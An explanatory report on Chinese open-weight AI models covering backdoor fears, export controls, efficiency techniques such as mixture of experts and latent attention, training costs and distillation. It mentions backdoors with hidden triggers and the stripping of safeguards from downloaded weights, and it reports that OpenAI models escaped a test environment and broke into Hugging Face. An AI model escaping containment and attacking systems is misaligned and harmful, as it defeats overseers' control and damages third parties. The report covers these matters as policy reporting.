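Some Americans worry that a Chinese model might pass data to China. James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist, told Scientific American that users might not know whether such models "phone home". Weights are numbers and can't transmit anything by themselves, so any leak would have to come through the surrounding software or an agent with internet access. Running the model on isolated servers removes most of that risk, but it wouldn't remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. A source told Axios that some in government wanted to publicise the possibility of backdoors in Chinese models, but Axios gave no example of one.

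Misuse is the more serious objection, and it applies to American open models as well. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research from May showing that people can quickly remove a model's safeguards once they have its weights. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it or block a dangerous user the way it could through an API.

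Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing all models for risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and keeping them out of the American market unless they pass. This would treat Chinese and American developers alike. It could keep a dangerous model off American cloud services, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading it elsewhere.

Open models can also help defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish their weights. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safety filters blocked the malicious code it needed to examine. It instead ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

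Both sides of the argument in Washington have money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. Nvidia, which lobbied against the restrictions, sells chips to companies that host open models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. But safeguards on open models are easy to remove whatever the critics' motives, and this may also come to worry Beijing. Uren cites reports that China was considering export restrictions on new open-weight models, and expects neither government to tolerate frequent releases of such powerful models for much longer.

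## How the companies built models with fewer advanced chips

The United States has so far left Chinese models on the market, but since October 2022 it has restricted the chips that Chinese companies need to train and run them. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, explains that the controls cover the most advanced AI chips, the fast memory used with them, and the equipment and software for making both. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that it could still sell in China, but the US government then restricted those too. In April 2025 it required a licence for one of them, the H20, of which Nvidia had sold more than a million the year before.

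President Donald Trump loosened the controls in December 2025 by allowing sales of the H200, a stronger chip than the H20 but two generations behind Nvidia's newest. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would judge applications for such chips case by case, instead of refusing them by default as it had before. The most advanced chips remain banned.

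According to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), the US government approved exports of 879,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. Tencent was approved for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000 and Baidu for 43,000. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records are labeled "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show how many chips arrived. The Chinese government, which wants companies to buy Chinese chips, also hesitated to allow imports of the H200.

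### The Journal's accounts of 2023 and 2026

In May 2023, seven months after the controls began, the Journal reported, in an article summarised by Tom's Hardware, that Chinese developers were combining whatever chips they could get and simplifying their software so that it needed less compute. UBS analysts estimated that training the model behind ChatGPT took 5,000 to 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Nvidia could no longer sell the A100 to companies like Alibaba and Baidu, but it could still sell them the H800, a version of the newer H100 with slower connections between chips. Matching a group of H100s might take three times as many H800s.

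Combining different chips is difficult because they must constantly exchange results during training, and faster chips may have to wait for slower ones. Software written for Nvidia's chips also needs extra work to run on Huawei's. American companies rarely tried combining chips, but researchers at Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei had experimented with mixtures of three generations of Nvidia chips and Huawei's own Ascend chips. Huawei had also trained a model on Ascend chips alone, with leading results on a few Chinese-language tasks. A software method from Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory might make up for a missing chip feature. "If it works well, they can effectively circumvent the sanctions," said Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis.

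Three years later, the Journal gave most of the credit to model design. Its August 2026 article on the founders also cited a calculation by the investment bank Jefferies that Chinese technology companies had invested less than one-fifth as much as their American counterparts. Researchers at Alibaba, Z.ai and other leading developers said they often received one-fifth of the high-end chips available to their peers at OpenAI and Google.

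The two figures are similar, but they measure different things. Jefferies compared company spending, while the researchers estimated how their own allocation compared with that of rivals whose internal figures they may not know. A company that invests a fifth as much would have fewer chips even without export controls, so the controls can't explain the whole shortage.

### Mixture of experts

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. A conventional model uses every weight to process every token, so doubling the weights roughly doubles the computation. A mixture-of-experts model divides the largest part of most layers into many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token.

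In DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, each of these layers has 256 experts to choose from and one more that processes every token. For each token, a small network called a router scores the 256 experts and picks the eight with the highest scores. Those eight and the permanent expert process the token, and the layer combines their results, giving more weight to the chosen experts with higher scores. Each layer has its own router, so the experts are chosen separately at each layer.

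V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, so it needs roughly one-eighteenth of the computation per token that a conventional model of the same size would need.

The Journal compares the router to a head chef who sends an order for spaghetti to the Italian cook. The comparison shows why most experts can stay idle, but an expert seldom specialises in a subject a person would recognise, such as law or cookery. The specialities develop during training and aren't assigned by engineers, and a single sentence may pass through hundreds of different experts.

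The design reduces computation but not memory use. The router might choose any expert for the next token, so all 671 billion parameters have to stay in memory, usually spread over many chips. If the router keeps choosing the same experts, the chips that hold them become overloaded while others sit idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek slightly lowered the scores of overused experts during training and raised those of underused ones.

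The chip shortage gave Chinese developers a strong reason to adopt mixture of experts, a design Google researchers had used in language models in 2017, before the shortage. By January 2026, almost all leading Chinese models, including Kimi K2, MiniMax M2 and Qwen3, had moved to the design, according to Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026).

### Multi-head latent attention

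DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for a long conversation. To choose the next token, a model uses all the earlier ones. To avoid processing them again each time, it stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value. The model uses the key to determine whether that token is relevant to the current step, and the value holds the information to use if it is.

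A model makes many such comparisons in parallel, using parts called attention heads. DeepSeek-V2 has 128 heads in each layer, and each head would normally store a 128-number key and a 128-number value for every token. That makes 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, and the total grows as the conversation gets longer.

With multi-head latent attention, the model instead compresses this information into one list of 512 numbers that all the heads share. It also stores 64 numbers that help it track the token's position, for a total of 576 numbers instead of 32,768. The model can compute each head's keys and values from the compressed list. It learns how to compress during training, so the list tends to preserve the information used to process later tokens.

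DeepSeek's May 2024 paper on V2 reports that the model needed 93.3% less memory for stored text than the company's previous large model, so the memory that had held one conversation could hold about 15 of the same length. Some of the saving came from storing each number less precisely, in about 6 bits instead of the usual 16. V2 could also generate text up to 5.76 times as fast, which helped DeepSeek set the low price that began the price war. Moonshot's K2 and K3 use variants of the method.

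### What DeepSeek-V3 cost to train

The $5.576 million training cost that made DeepSeek famous comes from its paper on V3. Training took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip.

According to the paper, this figure covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. Those experiments are a large part of the work, because a developer has to try many designs on smaller models and discard most of them before choosing one for a full training run. The figure also excludes salaries and the later training that turned V3 into R1.

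The $5.576 million that DeepSeek gave as V3's training cost doesn't include buying the chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, and if each cost $30,000, buying them would have taken about $61 million, eleven times the stated training cost. But DeepSeek could use the chips again for other models, so it would be unfair to count the whole purchase as part of V3's cost. The $5.576 million is useful for comparing V3's final training run with that of another model, but it doesn't show what a new company would have to spend to build a model.

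The H800's slow connections also reduced its capacity for the main calculations, because DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, or 15%, to manage communication with other chips.

### Chinese chips and computing abroad

In 2025 Huawei's Ascend 910B chip roughly matched the specifications of Nvidia's A100, MERICS reports, but it crashed often, and developers hesitated to move their models to Huawei's software. Nvidia's software, CUDA, is so well established that switching takes months of engineering. Manufacturing also limited supply. SMIC, the only Chinese company able to make such advanced chips at the time, had too little capacity for all the designers who wanted it, and China couldn't yet make the fast memory the chips needed.

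Chinese developers have begun to train models on Chinese chips. Baidu trained its Qianfan-VL models on more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips, and Z.ai trained GLM-Image entirely on domestic hardware, according to Hugging Face. Qianfan-VL interprets images and GLM-Image creates them, so neither proves that Chinese chips can train a leading general model. Z.ai's later work is stronger evidence. The company trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Ascend chips, Paul Triolo writes in Graylin and colleagues' report on the 2026 Shanghai conference.

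People in the industry told Alvin Graylin at the same conference that Huawei's chips were still about two generations behind the leading international ones. Huawei is trying to compensate by linking many chips together. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects up to 8,192 so they work like a single computer. Graylin considers this an expensive but workable way to train models. The approach does less to lower the cost of each token when customers use the models, because weaker chips still need more hardware and electricity to produce the same answer.

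The leading models still depend largely on Nvidia. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese companies mostly train them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they use through partners abroad. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), an opinion article first published in Fortune, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that such remote access provides a quarter of China's AI compute. It also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smuggled chips made up about a third of the total through 2025. The two estimates may not count the same total, so they can't simply be added together. But if either is roughly right, Chinese developers had considerably more compute than legal chip sales would suggest.

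The US government moved to limit remote access in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres that already provide it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The Fortune article objects that the rule controls the chips but not their rental. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January for a bill that would directly control rental, but the Senate has not passed it.

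### Distillation

Chinese developers can also save compute by learning from models that American companies have already paid to train. In distillation, a developer sends thousands of questions to a stronger "teacher" model, collects the answers, removes the poor ones and trains its own "student" model on the rest. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters the attraction is being able to use one expensive query repeatedly.

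Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train an existing Qwen model. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on this method, called distillation, could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

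In addition to Anthropic's accusations against Z.ai and Moonshot, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies in September 2026 of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Commerce Department officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in July, warning that some of the conduct might be intellectual property theft. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and, according to a US official, said they were open to acting against actual theft but made no firm commitment.

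Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competing models.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The papers that Reuters found show that the practice is common, but the examples it describes are academic projects or smaller models, so they reveal little about how K3 or GLM-5.3 acquired its abilities. To measure the effect, a developer would have to train the same model twice, with and without the American models' answers, and compare the results.

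But part of the official's claim is too strong. Collecting answers from a chatbot would not have given DeepSeek its attention method, which changes how the model works. Distillation more plausibly explains skills such as coding and mathematics, where a stronger model can supply worked solutions and software can often check them.

### How far behind China is

In August 2026, industry leaders told the Journal that China was only months behind. Some prominent Chinese developers had sounded much less confident at a meeting in Beijing in January. John Liu reports in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* that Justin Lin, who was leading the technical work on Qwen, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at "below 20 percent". Tang Jie of Z.ai said the gap might be widening.

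Both assessments can be right. A Chinese company can make impressive progress and still stay six months behind if it releases each new model six months after an equivalent American one. To overtake its rivals, it has to improve faster than they do or find something they have missed. Lin spoke six months before K3 and may have been too pessimistic about how close Chinese models would come, but the reason Lin gave still applies. Lin said American companies were putting huge amounts of compute into research on the next generation, while Alibaba was "relatively stretched thin".

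Laila Khawaja, the Gavekal analyst, made a similar point to the Journal. American companies have better chips and are more willing to spend money, so they do much more exploratory research that could lead to a breakthrough. Suppose a richer laboratory can run 50 experiments and a poorer one only 10, and each experiment has a one-in-twenty chance of producing a breakthrough. The richer laboratory has a 92% chance of at least one, and the poorer has a 40% chance. Multi-head latent attention is an example of the poorer laboratory succeeding, as it sometimes does.

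The chip shortage pushed DeepSeek and others to get more out of each chip, and the savings are real. But a rival with five times as many chips can adopt the same published methods and keep most of its advantage, which is the main weakness in the argument that scarcity has made China an equal competitor. Chinese companies also don't behave as though scarcity helps them. Liang Wenfeng told DeepSeek's investors in May that chips, more than people, accounted for the most critical gap with American companies, and the applications for 3.4 million American chips suggest that many Chinese buyers agree.

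Graylin concludes that the controls measurably hamper Chinese companies, which have not fully escaped them in training their best models. He also thinks that tightening the controls further would achieve less than before, because the companies have adapted to the shortage of advanced chips. His colleague Triolo expects more Chinese-made computing clusters to be available by the end of 2026, which would ease the shortage even if the chips remain weaker.

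Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, sees a different obstacle in China's shortage of people who take risks, despite its many talented people. Yao told the January meeting that China was very good at quickly catching up with or replicating Western technology but had yet to show that it could lead the creation of new approaches. More chips might also encourage risk-taking, since a failed experiment is easier to accept when it doesn't use up most of a team's computing allowance.

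Several Chinese developers are building models with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, To Vima reports. People in the industry estimate that Anthropic's latest models have more than 5 trillion. Similar size wouldn't necessarily mean similar ability, because ability also depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token, how much text it learned from and how many experiments its developer could run before training it.
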